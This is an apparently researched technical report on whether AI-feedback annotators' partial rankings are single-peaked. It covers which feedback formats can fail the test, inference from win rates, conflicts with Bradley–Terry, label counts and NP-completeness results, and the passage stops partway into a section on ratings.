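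A best-of-four choice is also a top order, with the three losers tied in last place. *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2016) compares possible single-peakedness with a model called single-peaked preferences with outside options. In that model, an annotator has a single-peaked ranking over one stretch of the axis, and she likes all the responses outside it equally, but less than those inside. For top orders, the two conditions accept exactly the same profiles. A developer would therefore get the same test result whether she treated the losers as unranked or as equally bad. In either case, majority preferences could still be cyclic, because possible single-peakedness, unlike the two older definitions, doesn't rule out cycles.

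### Annotators with no view on a pair

The assumption that each annotator has a complete ranking in mind is easiest to accept for pairs she has never seen, since she would probably have answered if asked. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators sometimes answer without holding a preference or make one up on the spot.

The assumption is harder to defend for a pair the annotator chose to skip. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, distinguish between calling options incomparable because the request is unclear or information is missing, and doing so because of a real conflict between one's aims. They cite the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 against forcing a decision on someone who can't choose. An annotator might find refusal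 safer and the plain answer more useful, and have no settled way to trade safety against usefulness.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes methods that model this kind of conflict by ranking the options from each of two points of view. These methods can leave a pair incomparable when the two rankings strongly disagree, even if both rankings are complete, so there is no missing answer for a developer to recover.

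Even if an annotator has no hidden ranking, a V-valley is a violation, because it consists of two comparisons she actually made. A U-valley is an inference about comparisons she didn't make. That inference still holds if she states a preference only when one response is better on every aim, and skips the pair when her aims conflict. Under that rule, if she prefers R to C and W to P, each of her aims ranks R above C and W above P. Each aim also ranks C and P in some order or ties them, so each has a V-valley. The U-valley would then show that none of her aims is single-peaked on that axis. A developer learns little from a U-valley only if there is no ranking of any kind behind the answers.

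Passing the test is weaker evidence, since an annotator who skipped every pair would pass on any axis. Training a reward model on the completion would be worse, because it would treat her as having made a trade-off she declined to make. Drago and colleagues instead keep "incomparable" as a fourth answer, alongside a preference either way and indifference, and learn a separate score for each aim. In their extension of the Bradley–Terry model, "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences between two options vary more across aims.

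They prove that with two or more aims, no model that gives the expected answer in clear-cut cases can have a convex loss, so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best one. The method also produces several scores for each response instead of one, so a developer who needs a single order must still decide how much each aim counts, including on pairs where the annotator would not make that decision.

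## Which kinds of feedback can show that annotators are not single-peaked?

A developer can rule out every axis only if at least two annotators have each made two or more comparisons among the same set of responses. Several common kinds of feedback always pass the test for possible single-peakedness, whatever the annotators think. These include one comparison per annotator, a best-of-four choice and a full ranking by a single labeler. Asking annotators for their worst response as well as their best takes one more click, and the feedback can then fail the test.

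### Feedback that always passes

A partial order conflicts with an axis only if it contains a V-valley or a U-valley, and either kind requires two comparisons by the same annotator. An annotator who has compared only one pair therefore fits every axis. Ten thousand such annotators would also fit every axis, even if half prefer C to P and the rest prefer P to C, because the test is whether each annotator's own answers have a single-peaked completion.

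The same thing happens when a dataset doesn't record who made each comparison. If Dora says that R and P are both better than C, her answers rule out the axis R, C, P. But if the developer stores them as two anonymous rows, the rows could have come from two people, and each person's single answer would fit any axis. The pooled win rates may still provide some evidence, but using it requires an assumption about who judged which pair.

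A best-of-N choice shows only that one response beats the other N−1. A V-valley needs two responses that both beat a response between them, and a U-valley needs two outer responses that each beat an inner one, so a single best-of-N choice can't contain either. Each person's best-of-four choice in Community Alignment therefore passes the test on every axis, however many people judge the prompt.

When only one labeler ranks a set of responses, her ranking always passes a test for single-peakedness, because any one ranking fits some axis. It can still rule out an axis chosen in advance. For example, a colleague could order nine responses from most cautious to most frank without seeing the labeler's ranking. A random ranking would fit that axis only about once in 1,400 tries, so the labeler's ranking is a severe test of it.

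### Asking for the worst response

If rankings are single-peaked, each annotator's last-ranked response must be at an end of the axis, so annotators who judge the same set can name at most two different worst responses. Elkind and colleagues note that checking this is often enough to show that a profile isn't single-peaked.

Choosing the best of four responses and choosing the worst each determine three pairwise comparisons. The best choice rules out none of the 12 possible axes (counting an axis and its mirror image as one), while the worst choice rules out the six that put the chosen response in the interior. Since an axis has only two ends, annotators can share one only if they name at most two different responses as worst. If n annotators picked their worst of four at random, this would happen with probability (6·2^n − 8)/4^n, which is 18 per cent for five annotators and 0.6 per cent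 for ten.

Annotators don't have to judge the whole set. Three annotators with two comparisons each can rule out every axis on three responses:

- One prefers both C and P to R.
- One prefers both R and P to C.
- One prefers both R and C to P.

Each response is now some annotator's worst, so none of them can go in the middle. Two annotators with two comparisons each can never rule out every axis, even with more responses. An annotator's two comparisons always include a response that loses and beats nothing, and they fit any axis with that response at an end. The developer can therefore fit both annotators by putting one's losing response at the left end and the other's at the right.

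The two comparisons should be linked, meaning that they share a response. If an annotator instead judges two separate pairs, such as R against C and P against W, her answers can form only a U-valley, and only on the two axes that have her two winners at the ends. Ruling out all 12 axes then requires at least six such annotators, each with a different pair of winners.

Linked comparisons can also be uninformative. If the developer asks everyone to compare R with C and R with P, an annotator who likes R best picks R both times, which rules out nothing. It is better to ask about one pair and then compare the loser with the third response. The loser of the second comparison is the worst of the three, so two comparisons are always enough to find it.

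### Two forbidden patterns

Ballester and Haeringer (2010), in *A characterization of the single-peaked domain*, prove that a profile of complete rankings is single-peaked exactly when it contains neither of two patterns. In one of them, three annotators each rank a different one of the same three responses last. For example:

- R ≻ C ≻ P
- P ≻ C ≻ R
- R ≻ P ≻ C

The majority ranking of these three annotators is R ≻ P ≻ C. It contains no cycle, so a profile that fails the test can still have a consistent majority.

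The other pattern involves two annotators and four responses. The annotators rank three responses in opposite orders, yet both prefer a fourth response to the one in the middle. Ballester and Haeringer call a profile without this pattern α-restricted. An example is:

- R ≻ W ≻ C ≻ P
- P ≻ W ≻ C ≻ R

The two annotators rank R, C and P in opposite orders, but both prefer the one-word answer (W) to the hedged one (C), perhaps because both dislike caveats. P and R are each ranked last by one annotator, so they must be at the two ends of the axis. The first annotator's two favourites, R and W, must be next to each other, so the order must be R, W, C, P. The second annotator's two favourites, P and W, must also be next to each other, but C separates them on this axis, so no axis makes both rankings single-peaked.

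Worst choices alone can't reveal the α-pattern, because its two annotators name only two worst responses between them. Each annotator's worst and second-worst responses are enough to reveal it without a full ranking of all four, because the order of her top two never affects which axes she fits. The axis only has to place those two next to each other.

The extra question may well be worth asking. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that every election it examined without the α-pattern also lacked the worst-response pattern, so checking for three different worst responses found no violations that checking for the α-pattern would have missed. Those elections had complete rankings, though, and a prompt with three responses can't contain an α-pattern.

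The α-pattern also shows why a developer shouldn't test each set of three responses separately. In the example, every set of three passes because two annotators can't name three different worst responses, but the four responses together fail. Ballester and Haeringer credit the economist Ken-ichi Inada with a similar example from 1964.

A developer can find such a conflict by combining overlapping sets, even if nobody sees all four responses. Suppose four annotators each find the worst of three:

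| Annotator | Responses judged | Worst | What follows for the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R, C, P | P | P is not between R and C |
| 2 | R, C, P | R | R is not between C and P |
| 3 | R, C, W | C | C is not between R and W |
| 4 | P, C, W | C | C is not between P and W |

The first two annotators together force C to lie between R and P. If W is on P's side of C, then C lies between R and W, which annotator 3 rules out. If W is on R's side, then C lies between P and W, which annotator 4 rules out. So no axis fits all four annotators, even though each made only two comparisons.

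If complete rankings are not single-peaked, a developer can always show this with at most three annotators and four responses. This is not guaranteed for partial rankings. Elkind and colleagues observe that a computer can check for any finite list of forbidden patterns in polynomial time, but Fitzsimmons and Lackner prove that finding a common axis for partial orders is NP-complete. So no finite list can cover every failure unless all NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. The conflict may involve a long chain of annotators, even if every small group of them is consistent.

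### What a pass is worth

Annotators whose rankings have nothing to do with an axis may pass by luck. Suppose n annotators rank three responses at random. They pass if at least one response is nobody's worst. For any one response, the chance of this is (2/3)^n. Adding the chances for all three responses counts some cases twice, namely those in which everyone names the same worst response. These have a total probability of 3·(1/3)^n, and subtracting it gives

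(3·2^n − 3)/3^n.

The table gives the chance that random complete rankings fit some axis, which is 0.78 for three annotators, 0.38 for five and 0.05 for ten. These values match an exact count in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, which also covers larger sets.

| Annotators | 3 responses | 4 responses | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.013 |
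| 5 | 0.38 | 0.05 | Below 0.003 | Below 10^(−12) |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | Below 10^(−6) | Below 10^(−32) |

If three annotators ranked three responses at random, their rankings would pass the test for single-peakedness on about 78% of prompts. A pass on one such prompt is therefore almost no evidence that the annotators are single-peaked. Many prompts together can still be informative, because a pass rate of 95% is well above what random rankings would produce on average.

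If annotators' rankings are single-peaked, that may show only that the annotators agree. Identical rankings always fit an axis, and nearly identical rankings often do. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* examines this with two models of correlated rankings. In the Pólya urn model, each annotator draws a ranking from an urn and returns it with extra copies, so later annotators tend to repeat earlier ones. When the second annotator copies the first about half the time, the rankings of ten annotators are single-peaked with a probability of at least 43 per cent for five responses and at least 10 per cent for ten responses.

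The Mallows model starts from one reference ranking and multiplies the probability of an annotator's ranking by a number φ, between 0 and 1, for each pair of responses she orders differently from the reference. When φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely, and when it is close to 0, nearly everyone submits the reference ranking. At φ = 0.05, even 50 annotators who rank five responses pass at least 49 per cent of the time. But the paper cites earlier estimates of φ from real datasets that run from 0.7 to almost 1, and concludes that rankings this varied have a negligible chance of being single-peaked under the model. Agreement is therefore a plausible explanation for a pass when annotators are nearly unanimous, but a poor one when their rankings vary widely.

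Passing a test for single-peakedness is better evidence of a shared axis when the annotators' disagreements leave few possible axes. If two annotators rank the responses in opposite orders, the axis must be one of those orders, and both describe the same axis read from different ends. Every other ranking can then be checked against that axis, which only 16 of the 120 possible rankings of five responses fit.

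Naming the axis in advance also makes a pass less likely to be luck. If n annotators rank three responses at random, their rankings all fit a given axis with probability (2/3)^n, which is 30 per cent for three annotators, 13 per cent for five and 2 per cent for ten. With three annotators, a pass on a named axis is still weak evidence, but it is stronger than a pass on at least one axis, which random rankings achieve 78 per cent of the time.

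### Collecting feedback that can fail

Halpern and colleagues list demonstrations, critiques and other written feedback among the forms of supervision that developers use, along with ratings and comparisons. A demonstration or critique doesn't by itself rank a set of responses, so the test doesn't apply to it. The table compares the other forms for a prompt with four responses. Its counts follow from the definitions of the two valleys.

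| Feedback from each annotator | Axes she rules out, of 12 | Fewest annotators who can rule out all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 0 | No number is enough |
| Best of four | 0 | No number is enough |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 6 |
| Two linked comparisons that find the worst of three | 4 | 3 |
| Worst of four, with or without the best | 6 | 3 |
| Best and second best of four | 6 | 3 |
| Thumbs up or down for each response | 0 or 6 | 3 |
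| Ratings | 0 to 8, depending on ties | 2 |
| Worst and second worst of four | 8 | 2 |
| Full ranking | 8 | 2 |

Thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback can rule out an axis because the responses an annotator approves must be next to each other on it. An annotator who approves two or three of the four responses rules out half the possible axes. Approving only one is equivalent to a best-of-four choice, which rules out none.

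A developer who wants a test of single-peakedness that the data can fail should have several annotators judge the same or overlapping sets of responses, and record which annotator gave each answer. Each annotator should make at least two linked comparisons. If annotators already pick the best response, they should also pick the worst, and the second worst if there are at least four responses. The annotator's choice of best response adds nothing to this test, but it shows where their peak is, which the developer needs to find the median.

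How comparisons are divided among annotators matters more than how many there are. Twenty annotators who make one comparison each can't show that their rankings are not single-peaked. If ten annotators each make two comparisons to find their worst of three responses, and their rankings are random, the comparisons will 95 per cent of the time show that the rankings are not single-peaked.

One way of saving comparisons would make the test useless. Elkind and colleagues describe how to learn a complete ranking of m responses from only m−1 comparisons when the axis is known and the annotator is single-peaked on it. The developer asks her to compare the two ends of the axis, puts the loser in the lowest open place, removes it from the axis and repeats. Dora, whose real ranking is P ≻ R ≻ C, would prefer P to R and then P to C. The developer would record P ≻ C ≻ R, which is single-peaked, and would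 never ask her to compare C with R, which would expose her dip at C. The recorded ranking always fits the axis because the method assumes the property that the developer wants to test.

The developer should also repeat some comparisons, because a valley may come from a careless answer. Similarly, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous, one-off answers about a single pair of responses cannot show why annotators split evenly. Two camps may firmly disagree, everyone may be answering at random, or nobody may have a preference and the interface forces a choice. Asking the same people again distinguishes the firm camps from the other two cases, and letting people abstain distinguishes those two from each other.

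The measure of lasting disagreement is twice the gap between how often two different annotators disagree and how often one annotator contradicts herself. If those rates are 50 and 20 per cent, the measure is 0.6. It would be 1 for two equal-sized groups with fixed, opposing views. The calculation assumes that an annotator's repeated answers are independent given her stable view. Someone who remembers her first answer and sticks to it will seem more certain than she is, so repeat questions should come well after the original ones.

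## Can the test be run when each annotator judges only one pair?

The test can be run if the annotators of each pair are a large random sample of the same population. A single comparison is consistent with a single-peaked ranking on any axis, so no annotator's answer can refute single-peakedness on its own. But if everyone in the population has a single-peaked ranking on a shared axis, the win rates on different pairs constrain one another, and a developer can check whether the observed rates satisfy those constraints. The check can miss violations, and uneven labelling errors can make single-peaked annotators fail it. Asking each annotator to compare a second, different pair reveals much that the win rates don't show.

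### Which response can stand in the middle?

If all rankings are single-peaked on the axis x, y, z, the nested groups of annotators imply that

P(x≻y) ≤ P(x≻z) ≤ P(y≻z).

If response y lies between x and z, it must beat z at least as often as x beats z, and beat x at least as often as z beats x.

Suppose 30 per cent of annotators prefer R to C, 45 per cent prefer R to P, and 70 per cent prefer C to P. C can be the middle option because it beats P more often than R does (70 against 45 per cent) and beats R more often than P does (70 against 55 per cent). R cannot be the middle option because it beats P less often than C does, and P cannot because it beats R less often than C does.

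Now suppose the three win rates are 60, 55 and 60 per cent. Then no response can stand in the middle.

| Middle response | Requirement that fails |
|---|---|
| C | C must beat R at least as often as P does, but the rates are 40% and 45% |
| R | R must beat P at least as often as C does, but the rates are 55% and 60% |
| P | P must beat C at least as often as R does, but the rates are 40% and 60% |

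The majorities nevertheless form a consistent ranking, R ≻ C ≻ P, which a reward model could match.

The size of a failure gives a minimum share of annotators whose rankings are not single-peaked. Since 60 per cent prefer R to C but only 55 per cent prefer R to P, at least 5 per cent must prefer both P to R and R to C. Their ranking is P ≻ R ≻ C, which dips at C. By the same reasoning, at least 5 per cent rank R last and at least 20 per cent rank P last.

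The inequality compares win rates within one population, so it matters who judges which pair. Suppose the cautious half of a population ranks R ≻ C ≻ P and the frank half ranks P ≻ C ≻ R. These rankings are single-peaked. But if the cautious half judges R against C and C against P, while the frank half judges R against P, the assignment alone creates a cycle in the recorded majorities, with R over C, C over P and P over R. A developer should therefore assign pairs at random, rather than letting annotators choose them or recruiting each batch from a different country.

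### Recovering the groups

If we assume that annotators' rankings of three responses are single-peaked on a known axis, we can also use the win rates to work out what share of annotators hold each ranking. The groups that prefer R to C, R to P and C to P are nested, so we can find these shares by subtraction. The table uses win rates of 30, 45 and 70 per cent.

| Ranking | Its share of annotators | Result |
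|---|---|---|
| R ≻ C ≻ P | P(R≻C) | 30% |
| C ≻ R ≻ P | P(R≻P) − P(R≻C) | 15% |
| C ≻ P ≻ R | P(C≻P) − P(R≻P) | 25% |
| P ≻ C ≻ R | 1 − P(C≻P) | 30% |

This calculation also proves that the inequality is sufficient. Whenever three win rates satisfy it, the four shares are non-negative and add up to 1, and a population with these shares has exactly those win rates. The test therefore rejects every set of three win rates that no single-peaked population could produce.

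Adding the two groups that favour C gives 40 per cent, with 30 per cent each for R and P. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for any number of responses on a known axis. The share of annotators who rank a response first is its win rate against its right-hand neighbour minus its left-hand neighbour's win rate against it. With nine responses, the eight win rates between neighbours are enough to locate the median peak without asking anyone to name a favourite.

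### Four or more responses

With more than three responses, every set of three must pass on the same axis. The definitions imply that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary.

Suppose each annotator has a number t, and these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For every pair, she prefers the response further left on the axis if its win rate is at least t, and otherwise the other response. The three win rates of any triple never decrease in the order of the inequality, so t can fall below all three, above all three or in one of the two gaps. These four cases give the four single-peaked rankings of the triple. Her choices therefore contain no cycle and no V-valley, so they form a single-peaked ranking of the whole set. Because t is spread evenly, the share of annotators who prefer the left response in each pair equals its win rate.

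In this imaginary population, the annotators form a line, and the preferred item in each pair changes at most once along it. Elkind and colleagues call this property single-crossing. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017) analyse choice probabilities from such populations in *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models*. They report that these probabilities uniquely determine the rankings and the share of annotators who hold each one, and that their model covers the single-peaked case.

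Without the single-crossing assumption, four responses are enough to lose this uniqueness. Consider two populations on the axis R, C, P, W:

- Half rank C ≻ P ≻ R ≻ W and half rank P ≻ C ≻ W ≻ R.
- Half rank P ≻ C ≻ R ≻ W and half rank C ≻ P ≻ W ≻ R.

Both populations are single-peaked and have the same win rate on every pair. They differ in whether the people who prefer C to P also prefer R to W, which the developer can't learn from any number of answers if each person judges only one pair. The developer would still recover the favourites, since in both populations half the people rank C first and half rank P first.

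### Errors that flip every label equally often

Annotators misread responses and click the wrong button. If they flip every label with the same probability e, a true win rate p becomes

q = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If the flip rate e is below one half, the observed win rate q rises with the true win rate p, so the larger of two win rates stays larger. The test therefore has the same result on the observed rates as on the true ones, and the majorities don't change. The same holds if a fixed share of annotators guesses at random on every pair, because guessing is equivalent to flipping half of their labels.

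Labelling errors do change the recovered groups. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the win rates of 30, 45 and 70 per cent become 34, 46 and 66, and C's share of first choices appears to be 32 per cent instead of 40. A developer can correct this by asking some annotators the same question twice. If they make errors independently at a rate e, they contradict themselves at a rate of 2e(1 − e), so a contradiction rate of 18 per cent implies e = 0.1. The developer can then solve the formula above for p.

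### The clash with Bradley–Terry

In practice, error rates are probably not uniform, because annotators more easily confuse two answers of similar quality. Errors are also more likely between similar answers in the Bradley–Terry model, and its win rates conflict with single-peakedness.

Under Bradley–Terry, a response with a higher score is more likely to beat any third response. The middle response of a triple must do at least as well against each outer response as the other outer response does, so its score must be at least as high as theirs. If the scores are distinct, the highest-scoring response in every triple must therefore be in the middle. Three responses can always be ordered this way.

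No axis works for four responses without ties, because the best response would have to stand between every two of the other three. An axis has only two sides, so at least two of those three must lie on the same side of the best response. Ties remove this conflict only if at most two responses score below the top. The argument requires only that the logistic function is increasing, so it applies to any model in which the win rate increases with the score difference.

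For example, let the scores be C 3, P 2, R 1 and W 0. On the axis R, C, P, W, P lies between C and W. C beats W 95 per cent of the time and P beats W only 88 per cent of the time, so at least 7 per cent of annotators must rank C ≻ W ≻ P. Every other axis has a larger shortfall. If the scores were a tenth as large, the shortfall on this axis would be about 2.5 points, too small to detect in a modest sample.

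If four or more responses have distinct scores, a developer therefore can't assume both that annotators are single-peaked on a shared axis and that Bradley–Terry describes their win rates exactly. She can still fit the model as an approximation, but a good fit would be evidence against the shared axis.

A failure might also reflect only uneven errors. Suppose every annotator believes that C ≻ P ≻ R ≻ W but makes errors at Bradley–Terry rates, which are higher for close pairs. Their real rankings are single-peaked because they are identical, yet their win rates fail the test. With three responses, such errors can instead lead to the wrong axis. If everyone believes R ≻ C ≻ P, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, only R passes as the middle response, whatever axis the annotators have in mind. A developer should use repeated questions to estimate the error rate for each pair before treating a failure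 as a fact about preferences.

### How many labels the test needs

The developer has only sample estimates of the true win rates. This matters most when the true rates are equal. If two equal camps rank R ≻ C ≻ P and P ≻ C ≻ R, all three win rates are 50 per cent, which only just satisfies the inequality. With equal-sized samples for each pair, the estimates will scatter around 50 per cent. By symmetry, each response has a 1-in-6 chance of passing as the middle one, and barring exact ties no two can pass together. So if the developer applied the inequality to the raw estimates, these single-peaked annotators would fail the test half the time, however large the samples.

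She should instead reject an axis only if a gap is too large to be chance, for instance more than two standard errors. If the rankings fit some axis, she will wrongly conclude that no axis fits three responses only if she rejects the true one. That axis has two inequalities, and each has about a 2.3 per cent chance of failing by this margin, so the total risk is below 5 per cent.

With 100 labels on each pair, the standard error of the difference between two win rates near one half is about 7 percentage points. The win rates of 60, 55 and 60 per cent fail the test by only 5 points on two of the three axes. A 5-point gap equals two standard errors when each pair has about 780 labels, and even then the estimated gap would exceed two standard errors only half the time.

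Ouaguenouni and colleagues give a more cautious calculation that holds for any true win rates. By their formula, a developer needs about 4,400 labels on each of the three pairs to be 95 per cent sure that every estimate is within 2.5 percentage points of the truth, which is enough to get the direction of a 5-point gap right.

Ordinary reward-model data have nowhere near this many labels per prompt. There are two ways around the shortage:

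- **Pool prompts with matching responses.** If each prompt has one cautious, one hedged and one frank response, and annotators are single-peaked in that order on every prompt, then the average win rates also satisfy the inequality. The developer has to label the responses in advance, without looking at the votes.
- **Compare models instead of single responses.** According to Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena contain 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user, but the users judged a shared set of models. The population in this case consists of users together with their prompts, so a failure might reflect differences between tasks as much as between people.

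Pooling can also hide violations, because prompts that fail in opposite directions may average out to a pass.

### What win rates cannot show

A pass shows that some single-peaked population could have produced the win rates, but the real population may not be single-peaked. Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare two populations. In the first, all six rankings of three alternatives are equally common. In the second, two equal camps hold opposite rankings, such as R ≻ C ≻ P and P ≻ C ≻ R. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so no number of one-pair answers can distinguish them. Yet the two camps are perfectly single-peaked, while a third of the annotators in the first population violate that structure by putting C last.

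The test can also find an axis when none fits the annotators' full rankings. For example, a population split evenly between R ≻ W ≻ C ≻ P and P ≻ W ≻ C ≻ R contains the α-pattern, so its rankings are not single-peaked on any axis. But its win rates pass the test on the axis C, W, R, P, because they are the same as those of a population split evenly between W ≻ C ≻ R ≻ P and P ≻ R ≻ W ≻ C, whose rankings are single-peaked on that axis.

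A developer can recover some of the missing information by asking other randomly drawn annotators to choose the best of three. One such choice never conflicts with an axis, but the choices become informative when she combines their totals with the win rates. Counting the annotators who prefer C to at least one of the other two responses gives

share ranking C last = 1 − P(C≻R) − P(C≻P) + share ranking C first.

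In the random population, C gets a third of the first choices, so the formula gives 1 − ½ − ½ + ⅓, or one third. In the two camps, nobody puts C first, so the formula gives zero. The developer can therefore measure the share of annotators with a V-valley at C, even though each person answers only one question. Asking annotators directly for the worst of three would be simpler for new data, but many projects already collect best-of-N choices.

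The same formula can distinguish single-peaked annotators from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that win rates determine every first-choice share under either assumption. But the shares differ. If C beats both R and P 73 per cent of the time and R and P split evenly, C should get 46 per cent of first choices from single-peaked annotators and 58 per cent under Plackett–Luce. The gap, about 11 points before rounding, is the share of annotators who rank C last under Plackett–Luce.

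### What a second comparison reveals

Asking the same question twice doesn't help distinguish the two populations above, because people in both may give the same answer every time. The measure of lasting disagreement from Saravanan and colleagues would then be at its maximum for both. Estimating it also takes many answers, since their bound requires about 880 repeated questions and 3,500 single answers on one pair to guarantee an error below 0.2 with 95 per cent confidence.

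The second comparison should be on a different pair that shares a response with the first. Suppose randomly drawn annotators compare C with R and then C with P. Anyone who prefers R to C and C to P has revealed their full ranking, as has anyone who gives the opposite answers. The developer also learns what share of people put C first and what share put it last. If a second random group compares R with each of the other two responses, and a third does the same for P, she can work out the shares of all six rankings without assuming an axis. This follows from the definitions, but label errors would make the shares less accurate.

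Two recent papers reach related conclusions for much larger sets of responses by assuming more about annotators. Both assume that each response has known numerical features and that each annotator values a response by a weighted sum of those features, using her own weights.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person determines the population's average weights, and so the response with the highest average value. It doesn't determine how far people differ. If half the population has certain weights and the other half has the exact opposite, every comparison splits evenly, whatever those weights are. Two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of weights. One answer shows which side of a plane a person's weights are on, and pairs of answers show how often the same people's weights are on given sides of two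 planes. A single graded question, which records whether someone strongly prefers a response, also determines the distribution for almost any threshold of "strongly".

The two comparisons can concern different prompts because the features connect them. But the proof requires that the developer can keep sampling from the population and that comparisons can point in any direction of the feature space. If the features are unknown, two answers about unrelated prompts do not show whether an annotator's ranking of one set has a valley.

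Even the result about averages depends on how annotators are modelled. Aiyer and Shao assume that annotators answer with Bradley–Terry noise, but assume nothing about how one person's values relate to another's. One comparison per person then can't reliably identify the response with the highest average value, because a slight preference held by many can outvote a strong preference held by few. They prove that the number of repeats needed for each person and task grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two models. These repeats measure how strongly people prefer one response, and the single-peaked test doesn't require that information.

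Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the same example of opposite weights to prove that one comparison per person is not enough. They propose asking each person to choose the best of three responses. They use an earlier result in econometrics to show that these choices determine the distribution of weights if the features vary enough and the developer selects which responses to show independently of people's tastes.

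They also simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and asked each user one question. Their method sorts users into types and trains a separate language model for each type. When users picked the best of three responses, the models predicted the choices of both opposed groups with 58 per cent accuracy, compared with 52 and 55 per cent when users compared pairs. Accuracy for the third group fell slightly, from 65 to 63 per cent. Models trained on a large dataset with the users' true types known reached between 71 and 77 per cent, so adding a third response closed only part of the gap.

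## How hard is it to find a common axis for partial rankings?

A computer can quickly check whether partial rankings fit a given axis. Finding an axis can be much harder, depending on the form of the feedback. Fast algorithms exist if every annotator rates or ranks all the responses, but the problem is NP-complete if each annotator makes only a few comparisons. This difficulty matters when many people judge one large set of responses, but not for a single prompt, where a computer can try every axis.

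### Checking a given axis

Fitzsimmons and Lackner check whether partial orders fit a given axis by looking for valleys in every set of four responses for every annotator. With m responses and n annotators, this takes O(m⁴·n) time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than m⁴·n. Doubling the annotators doubles the work, while doubling the responses multiplies it by about 16.

Filling an annotator's ranking from the bottom is faster than checking every set of four responses. For each response, the computer counts the unplaced responses the annotator ranks below it. A response can take the lowest free place only when its count is zero. Each comparison changes one count, once, so a hundred responses need at most 4,950 updates per annotator, whereas they contain 3.9 million sets of four.

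### From Betweenness to annotators

To prove that the problem is NP-complete when the axis is unknown, Fitzsimmons and Lackner translate another problem, called Betweenness, into annotators' comparisons. Betweenness is the problem of deciding whether items can be arranged in a line that meets every condition in a given list, where each condition has the form "b lies between a and c". The item b doesn't have to be next to a or c, and a may be on either side of it. Jaroslav Opatrny proved in 1979 that Betweenness is NP-complete.

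The translation turns each item into a response and each condition into two annotators with two comparisons each:

- One annotator prefers a to c and b to c, so c cannot lie between a and b.
- The other prefers b to a and c to a, so a cannot lie between b and c.

So b must be in the middle. Conversely, if b is in the middle, neither annotator has a V-valley. Neither can have a U-valley either, because each has compared only three responses. An axis therefore fits all the annotators exactly when it meets all the conditions.

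For example, we can represent "C lies between R and P" and "P lies between C and W" with four annotators. Their rankings fit only the axis R, C, P, W and its reverse. Adding "R lies between P and W" requires two more annotators, and no axis fits all six annotators' rankings.

A fast algorithm for finding a common axis would therefore also solve Betweenness quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) described the question as still unsolved in late November 2026. On the same day, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished AI breakthroughs.

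Each condition is easy to meet by itself, but meeting them all together is hard. Each allows two directions (a, b, c or c, b, a), and the direction chosen for one condition limits the choices for others that share its responses. Forty conditions have about a trillion combinations of directions.

No annotator in this proof makes more than two comparisons, so the problem is NP-complete even under that limit. If each annotator made only one comparison, the problem would be trivial because every axis would fit.

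The two comparisons identify the worst of three responses. This feedback is easy to analyse if all annotators judge the same three responses, and becomes hard only when they judge many different triples from a large set.

Knowing which responses belong at the two ends of the axis doesn't remove the difficulty. *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard* (2026), a paper on control theory, shows that Betweenness is still NP-complete with two extra items that every other item must lie between, because adding or removing these end items never affects the original conditions. By the same argument, a developer who knows the most cautious and the most frank of a hundred responses may still be unable to order the other 98 quickly.

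### One complete ranking may not be enough

Fitzsimmons and Lackner prove that deciding whether partial orders have a common axis is NP-complete even if the profile contains a complete ranking. Asking one annotator to rank every response does reduce the number of possible axes. If we place the responses from her last choice to her first, each must go in the leftmost or rightmost open position. For nine responses, this leaves 128 possible axes instead of 181,440, counting an axis and its mirror image as one, but the number left doubles with each extra response.

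This proof starts from Set Splitting, another NP-complete problem. Given some items and a list of trios, the task is to divide the items into two groups so that no trio is entirely in one group. A teacher faces this problem if she has to split a class between two buses and certain trios of students must not all travel together.

In the translation, each item becomes a response, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there is one extra response, x. One annotator ranks x first, then the others from the highest number down to 1. On any axis that fits her ranking, the numbers must fall with distance from x on either side, so the only remaining choice is whether each response goes to the left or right of x.

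Each trio becomes an annotator with two separate comparisons. For the trio 1, 2, 3, she prefers 1 to 2 and x to 3. If all three responses are on the left of x, the order is 1, 2, 3, x. The responses she prefers, 1 and x, are the outer ones, so they form a U-valley. If all three are on the right of x, the order is reversed and the same U-valley appears. If the trio is split, x has a response on each side, so it isn't an outer response and there is no U-valley. An axis therefore exists exactly when the items can be split as required.

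A small example shows how well a conflict can hide. Take seven items and these seven trios:

123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356

However the items are divided into two groups, at least one trio falls entirely in one group. The translation gives eight annotators, one with a complete ranking of eight responses and seven with two comparisons each. No axis fits all eight annotators, but any seven of them fit one. Without the annotator for 123, for instance, the axis 1, 2, 3, x, 7, 6, 5, 4 works because it splits every other trio. Without the annotator who gave the complete ranking, the axis 2, 1, 3, x, 7, 6, 5, 4 works for the other seven. A developer who tested seven or fewer annotators at a time would therefore not find the conflict.

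### Turning ratings into zeros and ones

The problem becomes easy when each annotator rates all the responses. Suppose three annotators give the four responses to the ibuprofen question these ratings:

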